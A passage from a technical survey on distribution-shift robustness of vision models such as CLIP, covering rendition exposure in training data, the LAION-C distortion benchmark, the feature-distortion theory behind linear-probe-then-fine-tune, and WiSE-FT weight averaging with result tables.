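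The team trained the same small CLIP model on three collections of 57 million images. They also used their classifiers to clean the test sets, because some contained pictures of the wrong kind. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures they labelled by hand, 22 were natural images and 119 were ambiguous. The table shows accuracy on the cleaned sets, averaged over five sets of natural images and seven of renditions, including several from DomainNet.

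| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions restored it, with little effect on accuracy on natural images. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images alone would probably not prevent the loss.

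On the photographic test sets, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it was much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained networks. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's advantage on two of the five usual sets, but not on the other three. The study did not remove photographs with odd viewpoints or cluttered rooms, so CLIP may also have often seen images like those in the three photographic sets.

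Some of what models learned from photographs carried over to renditions such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on this kind of image.

The classifiers were imperfect, but any renditions they missed would have helped the model trained on natural images, so the true effect may be larger than the table shows. More seriously, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each collection, so some classes may be common among photographs but rare among renditions. All the models were small, and their accuracy was low by current standards. Since the result hardly changed with the size of the training set, the team expects it to hold at larger scales.

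### LAION-C

Another approach is to build test images that are unlikely to exist on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this with artificial distortions. ImageNet-C had used blur, noise and compression for the same purpose, but web images often have these faults too. LAION-C distorts ImageNet validation photographs in six ways:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
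- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short line segments.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with squares, circles and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the strongest is meant to reduce either people or a standard vision transformer to guessing. The team grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could also take the test.

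The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were new by comparing LAION's images with those in LAION-C and ImageNet-C, using a standard measure of the distance between two collections of image features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence that the distortions are new, because a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar.

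Nineteen students took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G has the highest overall score of the models, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| | All six | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
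|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
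| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, but the comparison is less clear than the overall scores suggest. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the row for the best person combines results from different people. The models' lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. The strongest sticker distortion hides about 92% of the object, and the team suspects that models classify these pictures from what remains of the background. The models also made different mistakes from people, so a high score doesn't mean that a model recognises objects the way people do.

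The results are mixed on whether web training helps with unfamiliar distortions. The fine-tuned CLIP model scored nearly 38 points higher than the ResNet-50, but it is also much larger and has a different architecture. A smaller CLIP model, trained on LAION and then fine-tuned, scored 36.4%, while a transformer of similar size pretrained on the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost identical, at 85.4% and 85.5%. The smaller CLIP model divided its images into coarser patches, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but this comparison gives no sign that web training helps.

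The team started with a large CLIP model already fine-tuned on ImageNet and trained it further on about 336,000 distorted ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while falling only from 99.8% to 99.2% on undistorted pictures. The team ran the experiment to show that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them, but the results also show how much a score can depend on familiarity with a distortion.

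### Two readings of CLIP's robustness

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data, but they disagree about whether accuracy that comes from familiar data should count as robustness.

One view is that broad training data is a legitimate way to make a classifier robust, just as people learn to read cartoons by looking at cartoons. The pruning experiment supports this view, because CLIP's accuracy did not depend on having seen near-duplicates of the test drawings. Collecting suitable data is also a practical way to avoid a failure when the kind of shift is known in advance.

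The other view is that researchers use the shifted sets to predict how a model will behave in conditions nobody foresaw, and that familiar styles can't test this. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues take this view and say that training on web data creates an illusion of generalisation. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports a related weakness in CLIP models adapted to new tasks. When a shift was rare in pretraining, even a mild version of it could reduce accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch. The two-reference baseline of Shi and colleagues, which removes most of CLIP's apparent advantage, also fits this view.

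The evidence favours the second view for drawings and other renditions. A model that loses more than half its accuracy when renditions are missing from its training data has only a limited ability to handle new styles. The case is weaker for shifts between kinds of photograph, where CLIP keeps its advantage after both pruning and the removal of renditions, for reasons still unknown. The scores are useful under either view, but a high score on ImageNet-R is better evidence of how a model will handle other paintings and toys than of how it will handle a kind of image that is rare on the web.

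### What fine-tuning may be losing

CLIP may classify sketches well because it saw many during pretraining. If so, fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains almost no sketches, may lower its accuracy on them. The training rewards features that identify objects in photographs and does nothing to preserve those needed only for drawings. Adding varied pictures to the fine-tuning data, or limiting how far the weights move, should then protect the styles that pretraining covered, but neither would necessarily help with shifts absent from pretraining.

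If fine-tuning damages a more general ability, the model should also become less accurate on distortions it has never seen. A good robust fine-tuning method should then help on those too, and improvements on the five usual sets would better predict performance elsewhere.

Style alone can't explain the losses that Wortsman and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning, because accuracy also fell on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. Fine-tuning could still be reducing the model's coverage of unusual scenes and viewpoints. Crabbé and colleagues found that the outliers in CLIP's image vectors disappear during fine-tuning, so the features change substantially, but this fits either explanation.

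Testing the same CLIP model on LAION-C before and after fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that fine-tuning had erased more than knowledge of familiar styles. The CLIP scores in the table above can't show such a drop because they come from models already fine-tuned on ImageNet. Another test would be to fine-tune the CLIP model trained only on natural images. If fine-tuning mainly erases knowledge of particular styles, that model should lose little accuracy on renditions, because it had learned little about them.

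## Training the final layer first: the feature-distortion account

Full fine-tuning usually starts with a final layer of random weights on top of the pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this random start is a large part of why full fine-tuning can do poorly on out-of-distribution images. While the final layer is still wrong, training changes the features to compensate, mainly for images like those in the training set. The final layer then adapts to the changed features, so it works badly on images whose features changed less.

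Their remedy, which they call LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from that point. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Other researchers had already used the two steps as a rule of thumb, but not to make models robust.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifted test sets. They started from CLIP for ImageNet and DomainNet. For the other datasets, they used ResNet-50s pretrained on unlabelled images with MoCo, a contrastive method that uses no text. They chose learning rates and stopping points using only reference accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

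| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a different collection of the same classes | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, 30 broad classes such as fruit | Other members of the same classes | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, 17 animal classes | Other members of the same classes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
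| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, -R, -Sketch and -A (average) | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| **Average of all ten sets** | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On the reference data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, the linear probe 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than the probe on reference data but about 7 points lower on shifted data. LP-FT improved on full fine-tuning by about 1 point on reference data and 10 points on shifted data. The probe's small lead over LP-FT on Entity-30 is within the margin of error.

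The 7-point average covers very different results. Full fine-tuning did better than the probe only on the two repeat collections, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. It trailed the probe most on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, by 18 to 24 points, and all three experiments started from CLIP. With the other pretrained models, the probe never led by more than 5 points.

### The ImageNet results

For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues used the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 and did not test on ObjectNet.

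| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 79.7% | +2.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% | +1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% | −18.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | −5.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% | −17.9 |

LP-FT also scored 81.7% on ImageNet, so it lost no accuracy there compared with full fine-tuning. On the four shifted sets, its average (calculated from the paper's overall average) was about 12.5 points higher than full fine-tuning's and 2.5 points higher than the probe's. The main comparison does not include the zero-shot model, but the small zero-shot CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 57.2% on the same four sets. If the two models are comparable, LP-FT raised accuracy on shifted data by about 3 points, while full fine-tuning lowered it by about 9.

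Kumar and colleagues trained every method for ten epochs, which LP-FT divided equally between its two stages. They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for full fine-tuning but only 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT. Wortsman and colleagues found that lower rates preserve more accuracy on shifted data, so the difference in rates may explain some of LP-FT's lead, although Kumar and colleagues report that the comparison was not particularly sensitive to the learning rate. They also randomly cropped and mirrored the training images for full fine-tuning only, but leaving this out made full fine-tuning worse on both in-distribution and shifted data.

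### Why the features change unevenly

The theory uses a much simpler model than CLIP. A matrix *B* turns an input *x* into *k* features, and a vector *v* of final-layer weights turns the features into one number:

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*.

Training minimises the squared difference between *f*(*x*ᵢ) and the correct output *y*ᵢ, added up over the training examples. The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is

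Σᵢ 2(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ) *v* *x*ᵢᵀ.

If an input *u* is at right angles to every training input, each product *x*ᵢᵀ*u* is zero, so no training step can change *Bu*, the features of *u*. Features change only in directions that the training data span. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*. The same final layer *v* applies to every input, so when it adapts to the changed features, it also changes the model's output for inputs whose features have stayed the same.

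A small example shows the effect. Suppose that each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂) and the correct output is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). The model has one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, which it multiplies by a final-layer weight *v*. Pretraining has set the feature weights to (0.707, 0.707), which point in exactly the same direction as the true weights, and *v* starts at 0. The training data all lie on the first axis, with input (1, 0) and correct output 1.

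*Linear probing* keeps the feature weights fixed and raises *v* to 1.414, where 0.707*v* = 1. The model's overall weights, *v* times the feature weights, are now (1, 1), so its predictions are correct on both axes, although it trained on only one.

*Full fine-tuning* changes *v* and *b*₁ together, while *b*₂ stays at 0.707 because *x*₂ is always 0 in training. The loss is (*vb*₁ − 1)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

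d*v*/d*t* = −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*b*₁ and d*b*₁/d*t* = −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*v*.

Multiplying the left equation by *v* and the right one by *b*₁ makes their right-hand sides equal. So *v*² and *b*₁² grow at the same rate, and *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 1. Substituting *b*₁ = 1/*v* gives *v*² − 1/*v*² = −0.5, so *v* ≈ 0.884 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.132. The overall weights are (1, 0.884 × 0.707), or about (1, 0.62). The model fits its training data perfectly but outputs 0.62 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

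*LP-FT* starts full fine-tuning from the probe's solution, *v* = 1.414. The training error is already zero there, so both gradients are zero and the model stays at (1, 1).

Stopping full fine-tuning early would not help in this example. The weight on the second axis rises steadily from 0 to 0.62, so it is closest to the right answer at the end.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three main assumptions:

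- *Good pretrained features.* The features must be close to ideal ones that work for both reference and shifted data. This is plausible if pretraining covered both kinds of input, as CLIP's pretraining did for photographs and drawings.
- *A large shift.* The shifted data must include directions that the training data do not span.
- *More parameters than data.* If inputs have *d* dimensions and training data span *m* of them, *m* must be smaller than *d* − *k*. Typical sizes might be *d* = 10,000, *m* = 5,000 and *k* = 100. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which of them training reaches.

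Let *L* be the model's average squared error on shifted data. At every moment of full fine-tuning,

√*L* ≥ √σ · ( (cos θ / √*k*) · min(φ, φ² / ‖*w*\*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*\*‖)² − ε ).

Here *w*\* is the vector of true weights and ε bounds the distance of the pretrained features from the ideal ones. The number σ measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ describes how the pretrained features lie relative to the directions missing from training, and cos θ is zero if some combination of features lies entirely within the training directions. The most important quantity is φ, the error of the starting final layer *v*₀ compared with the ideal one *v*\*:

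φ² = |(*v*₀ᵀ*v*\*)² − (*v*\*ᵀ*v*\*)²|.

If the features are perfect, ε is zero. A random or zero final layer almost certainly has φ above zero, in which case some error on shifted data will remain however long training lasts. The proof uses the same kind of conserved quantity as the example. To be right in the unseen directions, the final layer would have to move close to *v*\*, but moving it that far would also change the features in the training directions so much that the model would be wrong there.

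Under these conditions, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. On reference data, full fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, because only it can adjust them to fit. This matches the trade-off seen in the experiments.

The proof for LP-FT is much narrower because it assumes perfect features, as in the example. In that case the linear probe already has no error, so the fine-tuning stage does nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this a first result. They could not prove a bound on LP-FT's error with imperfect features, so the evidence for preferring LP-FT to a plain linear probe comes from the experiments.

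### Checks on real networks

If the account is right, full fine-tuning should move features more for reference images than for shifted ones, and LP-FT should move both much less. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features an average of 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. LP-FT moved them 0.0011 and 0.0009, about a twentieth as far. LP-FT reduced the movement by a factor of about nine on the satellite images and about a thousand on DomainNet.

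Reference features moved more in nine of the ten comparisons, all except full fine-tuning on satellite images. But on Living-17 the difference was only about 11%, whereas in the linear model the features in unseen directions do not move at all. Photographs of polar bears and black bears have a lot in common, so training on one will change the features of the other. These measurements are strong evidence that a trained final layer keeps the features in place, but weaker evidence that uneven movement lowers accuracy on shifted data.

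Early stopping did not make full fine-tuning as accurate as the probe on average. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test data, which a practitioner could not do, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe. The satellite images were again an exception, with full fine-tuning about 3 points ahead.

The result on Living-17 reversed with weaker pretrained features. Starting from an older MoCo model, about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animals and the probe 66%. The numerical example can reproduce this reversal. If the feature weights start at (0.6, 0.8), the probe predicts 1.33 on the unseen axis and full fine-tuning predicts 0.73, which is slightly closer to the correct value of 1. If they start at (0.8, 0.6), the predictions are 0.75 and 0.51, so the probe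 is closer. Errors in the features and errors from fine-tuning can cancel or add up, which is why the theorem subtracts ε.

Other ways of protecting the features recovered part of the accuracy lost on Living-17. Full fine-tuning scored 77.7% on the shifted animals in this comparison. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the final layer raised that to 80.4%, and penalizing changes to the encoder's weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6% and was also the most accurate on the reference animals.

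LP-FT outperformed full fine-tuning under distribution shift even when the two had the same reference accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues compared two partly trained models that both scored 97.2% on the reference test set. On STL, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%.

### CLIP already has a good final layer

In the theorem, feature distortion comes from a random final layer, but a zero-shot CLIP model already has a working final layer, built from the class names. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting fine-tuning from that layer but did not test the idea. Wortsman and colleagues did start from it, and full fine-tuning still lowered their model's average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points, so a random final layer is not the whole cause of the drop.

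Starting with a better final layer does seem to reduce the damage from full fine-tuning. On the four shifted sets that both teams used, full fine-tuning averaged 10 points below training only the final layer in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, and 4 points below it in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment. The models and training settings also differed, so the final layer's starting point may not fully explain the smaller gap.

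Some remaining distortion fits the theory, because the zero-shot final layer is good but imperfect. It misclassifies almost a quarter of ImageNet's test images, and training will change the features to correct similar mistakes on the training images. In the example, starting *v* at 1.2 instead of 1.414 leads to final weights of (1, 0.89). The second weight, for the unseen axis, is still wrong but much closer than 0.62.

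Feature distortion cannot explain the losses that Wortsman and colleagues found after training only the final layer, because that training leaves the features unchanged. Those losses must come from fitting the final layer to ImageNet photographs. The theorem does not cover them because it compares full fine-tuning with a linear probe, not with a zero-shot model.

LP-FT is also slightly less accurate than a probe on shifted data in some experiments with CLIP. On Living-17, starting from CLIP ViT-B/16, the probe scored 87.6% on shifted data, LP-FT 86.1% and full fine-tuning 81.5%. With a CLIP ResNet-50, the scores were 78.6%, 77.0% and 67.3%.

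### A study in which linear probing came last

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking on DomainNet styles left out of fine-tuning. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five methods that train a small number of parameters inside the network. Linear probing scored lowest on the unseen styles, at 61% ± 5 points, and full fine-tuning scored highest, at 73% ± 2 points.

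Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet, where the probe beat full fine-tuning by 24 points. The result most likely reversed because the pretrained models differed. Kumar and colleagues started from CLIP, which was trained on many drawings and paintings as well as photographs. Li and colleagues' network was pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so its features were probably poor for infographics and quick doodles. That would violate the assumption that the pretrained features are good, and a probe cannot improve them. Kumar and colleagues had warned that a probe might not win on DomainNet after pretraining on ImageNet alone.

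*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that when new data differ from the pretraining data, probes on the last layers of vision transformers do badly, while features from intermediate layers work better. A linear probe normally uses the last layer, so it may miss useful features from earlier layers.

The results for the other five strategies suggest that the features needed only a little adjustment. All five did about equally well on the unseen styles, and two of them trained only 0.07% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The training style also mattered. Models fine-tuned on photographs averaged 64% on the other styles, while models fine-tuned on infographics averaged 73%, even though photographs were closest to the pretraining data.

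The two studies also scored models differently. Li and colleagues report each model's best score on the unseen styles at any point in training. This difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, since Kumar and colleagues' probe kept its lead on DomainNet when they chose stopping points similarly. Li and colleagues don't give a formula for their measure of robustness on the unseen styles, so their percentages are safer for ranking the strategies than for comparing results across papers.

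The choice of pretrained model can matter just as much outside image classification. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models for electrical recordings of the brain did worse than training a probe in 28 of 109 conditions. One model, EEGPT, lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, while another, CBraMod, gained in 19 of 25. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion but does not test this directly by trying LP-FT.

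### Later explanations of LP-FT

Kumar and colleagues explain LP-FT by the accuracy of the final layer at the start of fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, add a second cause, the size of its weights. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights. In this approximation, one epoch of fine-tuning changes the features of an input *x* by

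η Σᵢ Θ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *V*₀ᵀ δᵢ.

η is the learning rate, and Θ describes how strongly training on example *x*ᵢ affects the features of *x*. *V*₀ is the starting final layer, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the model's predicted probabilities. Training the final layer first makes δᵢ smaller, as Kumar and colleagues' account implies.

A larger *V*₀ makes the features change more, and the final layer then multiplies that change to produce the class scores, so the part of the score change that comes from the features grows with the square of *V*₀. If the final layer is ten times as large, the features have to move only about a tenth as far to produce the same change in scores.

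Linear probing makes the final layer's weights much larger, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa, a language model, on text classification. On two small datasets, probing made these weights about 26 and 40 times larger, while full fine-tuning hardly changed their size. When they rescaled the final layer before fine-tuning, the features almost always changed less with larger weights.

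Large weights can also make a model overconfident. On one of the two datasets, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant, which does not change the predicted classes, cut the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for full fine-tuning. The theory covers only one epoch of training, and Tomihari and Sato did not test it on images.

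Preserving the pretrained features is a disadvantage if the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a small nonlinear network that has already learned all but one of the features it needs. Linear probing gives the existing features the wrong weights because those weights compensate for the missing feature. LP-FT then starts fine-tuning from these weights and does not reach zero test error.

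Their alternative trains both layers together but updates the final layer infinitely faster than the features. In their model, a unit changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a small unit left unused by pretraining can learn the missing feature while the larger pretrained units barely move. The number of training examples needed grows linearly with the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the network already has. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features, and it covers ordinary test error, not error on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues tried a milder version of this idea, with a learning rate ten times higher for the final layer, and it helped less than LP-FT on Living-17.

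*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) suggests another reason for LP-FT's success, based on experiments with the language model BERT. Separate runs of full fine-tuning can end in different *basins*, regions of low loss with higher loss between them, and models in different basins can generalise differently. Training only the final layer is a convex problem, so repeated runs approach the same solution and then begin full fine-tuning in the same basin. LP-FT may work partly by avoiding the worse basins. The resulting models are more alike, so combining their predictions helps less.

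## Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models

LP-FT changes where fine-tuning starts. WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman and colleagues, leaves fine-tuning as it is and edits the finished model. The name stands for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". The first step is to fine-tune the zero-shot model in the usual way, keeping a copy of the original weights. The second is to average the old and new weights, one number at a time:

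θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model. The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the zero-shot model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.34 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.32. The result is one network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than either original model.

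Every layer in one model needs a matching layer in the other, including the final one. CLIP's final layer can be built from the class names before any fine-tuning. An ordinary pretrained network has no final layer for the new classes, so there would be nothing to average the fine-tuned final layer with.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several classifiers, usually by averaging their class scores, and is often more accurate than any of its members. If fine-tuning has changed only the final layer, from *W*₀ to *W*₁, WiSE-FT is exactly such an ensemble. The features *g*(*x*) are the same in both models, so

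*g*(*x*)ᵀ[(1 − α)*W*₀ + α*W*₁] = (1 − α) · *g*(*x*)ᵀ*W*₀ + α · *g*(*x*)ᵀ*W*₁,

and the right-hand side is the average of the two models' scores.

This no longer holds when every layer has changed, because a network multiplies the results of one layer by the weights of the next. For example, a network with two weights, *f*(*x*) = *vbx*, outputs *x* both when *v* = *b* = 1 and when *v* = *b* = −1. Averaging the two outputs gives *x* again, but averaging the weights gives *v* = *b* = 0, so the network outputs zero for every input.

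Averaging can fail just as badly with real networks. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random weights, showing them the pictures in different orders, and the averaged networks did no better than guessing. Averaging worked when the two networks had shared the early part of their training. A fine-tuned CLIP model shares all of its pretraining with the zero-shot model, which is probably why WiSE-FT can work.

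There is one case in which averaging all the weights must work as well as averaging outputs. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the scores change in proportion to the movement, as in the approximation that Tomihari and Sato use. Then *f*(θ) = *f*(θ₀) + ∇*f*(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), and putting in the averaged weights gives

*f*(θ₀) + α∇*f*(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)*f*(θ₀) + α*f*(θ₁).

Wortsman and colleagues tried averaging the weights and averaging the outputs after full fine-tuning. Both worked well, but their results differed, so the approximation does not fully explain the results. Averaging outputs takes twice the compute, since every picture has to go through two networks, but it works with a fine-tuned model of any design.

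### Results on ImageNet and the shifted sets

The main experiment used CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, with α = 0.5.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, then averaging | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Training the final layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Training the final layer only, then averaging | 83.7% | 75.9% |

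After full fine-tuning, averaging raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 8.3 points and on ImageNet by 0.6. The ImageNet gain is unexpected, because half of each averaged weight comes from the zero-shot model, which scores almost 10 points lower on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model. The gains on shifted data were largest on ImageNet-A (14.5 points) and ImageNet-R (9.6), where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy the most. The averaged model was also more accurate than the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets, though by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 9.0 on ImageNetV2.

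When only the final layer had been trained, averaging raised accuracy by 3.3 points on the shifted sets but lowered it by 1.5 points on ImageNet. The drop on ImageNet resulted from the choice of α. At α = 0.8, the model scored 85.3% on ImageNet, no lower than without averaging, and 74.8% on the shifted sets, still 2.2 points higher than without averaging.

Averaging looks less successful on ImageNetV2 when measured by effective robustness. The zero-shot model is 5.8 points above the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score, based on the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted. The fully fine-tuned model is almost exactly on the line, and the averaged model is 1.8 points above it, so averaging restored about a third of the lost effective robustness. The averaged model also had the highest accuracy of the three.

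Other pretrained models gave similar results, with some important differences. BASIC-L and ALIGN, like CLIP, were trained on images with text. ViT-H/14 was trained on Google's labelled JFT images, and Wortsman and colleagues built its zero-shot final layer by manually matching 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes. Each cell of the table gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy over the five shifted sets.

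| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.1% | 81.3% / 53.8% | 81.7% / 63.0% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained on JFT | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |

Averaging at α = 0.5 improved accuracy on the shifted sets over full fine-tuning for all four models in the table, but it improved ImageNet accuracy for only two of them. The other two, ALIGN and ViT-H/14, lost about 2 points or more on ImageNet. BASIC-L gained 7.1 points on the shifted sets over its fine-tuned version but was still 0.7 points below its zero-shot version. Averaging also improved shifted accuracy over full fine-tuning on satellite and wildlife images.

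### The learning rate

One argument for WiSE-FT is that ordinary fine-tuning is sensitive to the learning rate. Rates that give almost the same accuracy on ImageNet can differ by as much as 8 points on shifted data. In experiments with ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging makes the choice of learning rate much less important. Even at a rate where fine-tuning alone did badly on shifted data, varying α produced models as good as or better than any they got by changing the learning rate, training for fewer epochs, stopping early or penalising movement away from the zero-shot weights. Unlike trying another learning rate, trying another α requires no new training.

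The only other approach that did as well was also a form of weight averaging. An *exponential moving average* keeps a running average μ of the weights during training, updated at every step by

μₜ = β · μₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · θₜ.

If μ starts at the zero-shot weights, those weights still make up a share β^*T* of the average after *T* steps. The result is the same as applying WiSE-FT, with α = 1 − β^*T*, to a running average of the weights from later steps. Ten epochs on ImageNet in batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps, so β = 0.9999 corresponds to α ≈ 0.92, and β = 0.99999 to α ≈ 0.22. A small change in β can therefore change α a lot, and β has to be set before training, whereas α in WiSE-FT can be chosen afterwards.

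### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the data the model will be used on. For the two CLIP models, the best α raised the average of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets by at most 0.4 percentage points over α = 0.5.

Their tables also report results for an "optimal" α, which they choose separately for each column using the test images. For the large CLIP model this gives 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the shifted sets, but no single model has both scores. The ImageNet score needs an α of 0.6 to 0.7, where shifted accuracy is between 74.9% and 76.0%, and the shifted score needs α = 0.35, where ImageNet accuracy is 85.7%. In practice nobody can choose α this way, because it requires labelled images from the shifted distributions, which fine-tuning did not have.

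Choosing the α with the highest ImageNet accuracy tends to give values too close to the fine-tuned model. For ALIGN it gives 0.90 or 0.95, which loses most of the gain on the shifted sets. A more cautious rule would take the smallest α that matches the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet. The full sweeps over α show how this rule would have performed.

| Model | Smallest α with no loss on ImageNet | Shifted accuracy at that α | Best shifted accuracy at any α |
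|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.40 | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| BASIC-L | 0.20 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ALIGN | 0.85 | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained on JFT | 0.90 | 71.2% | 72.5% |

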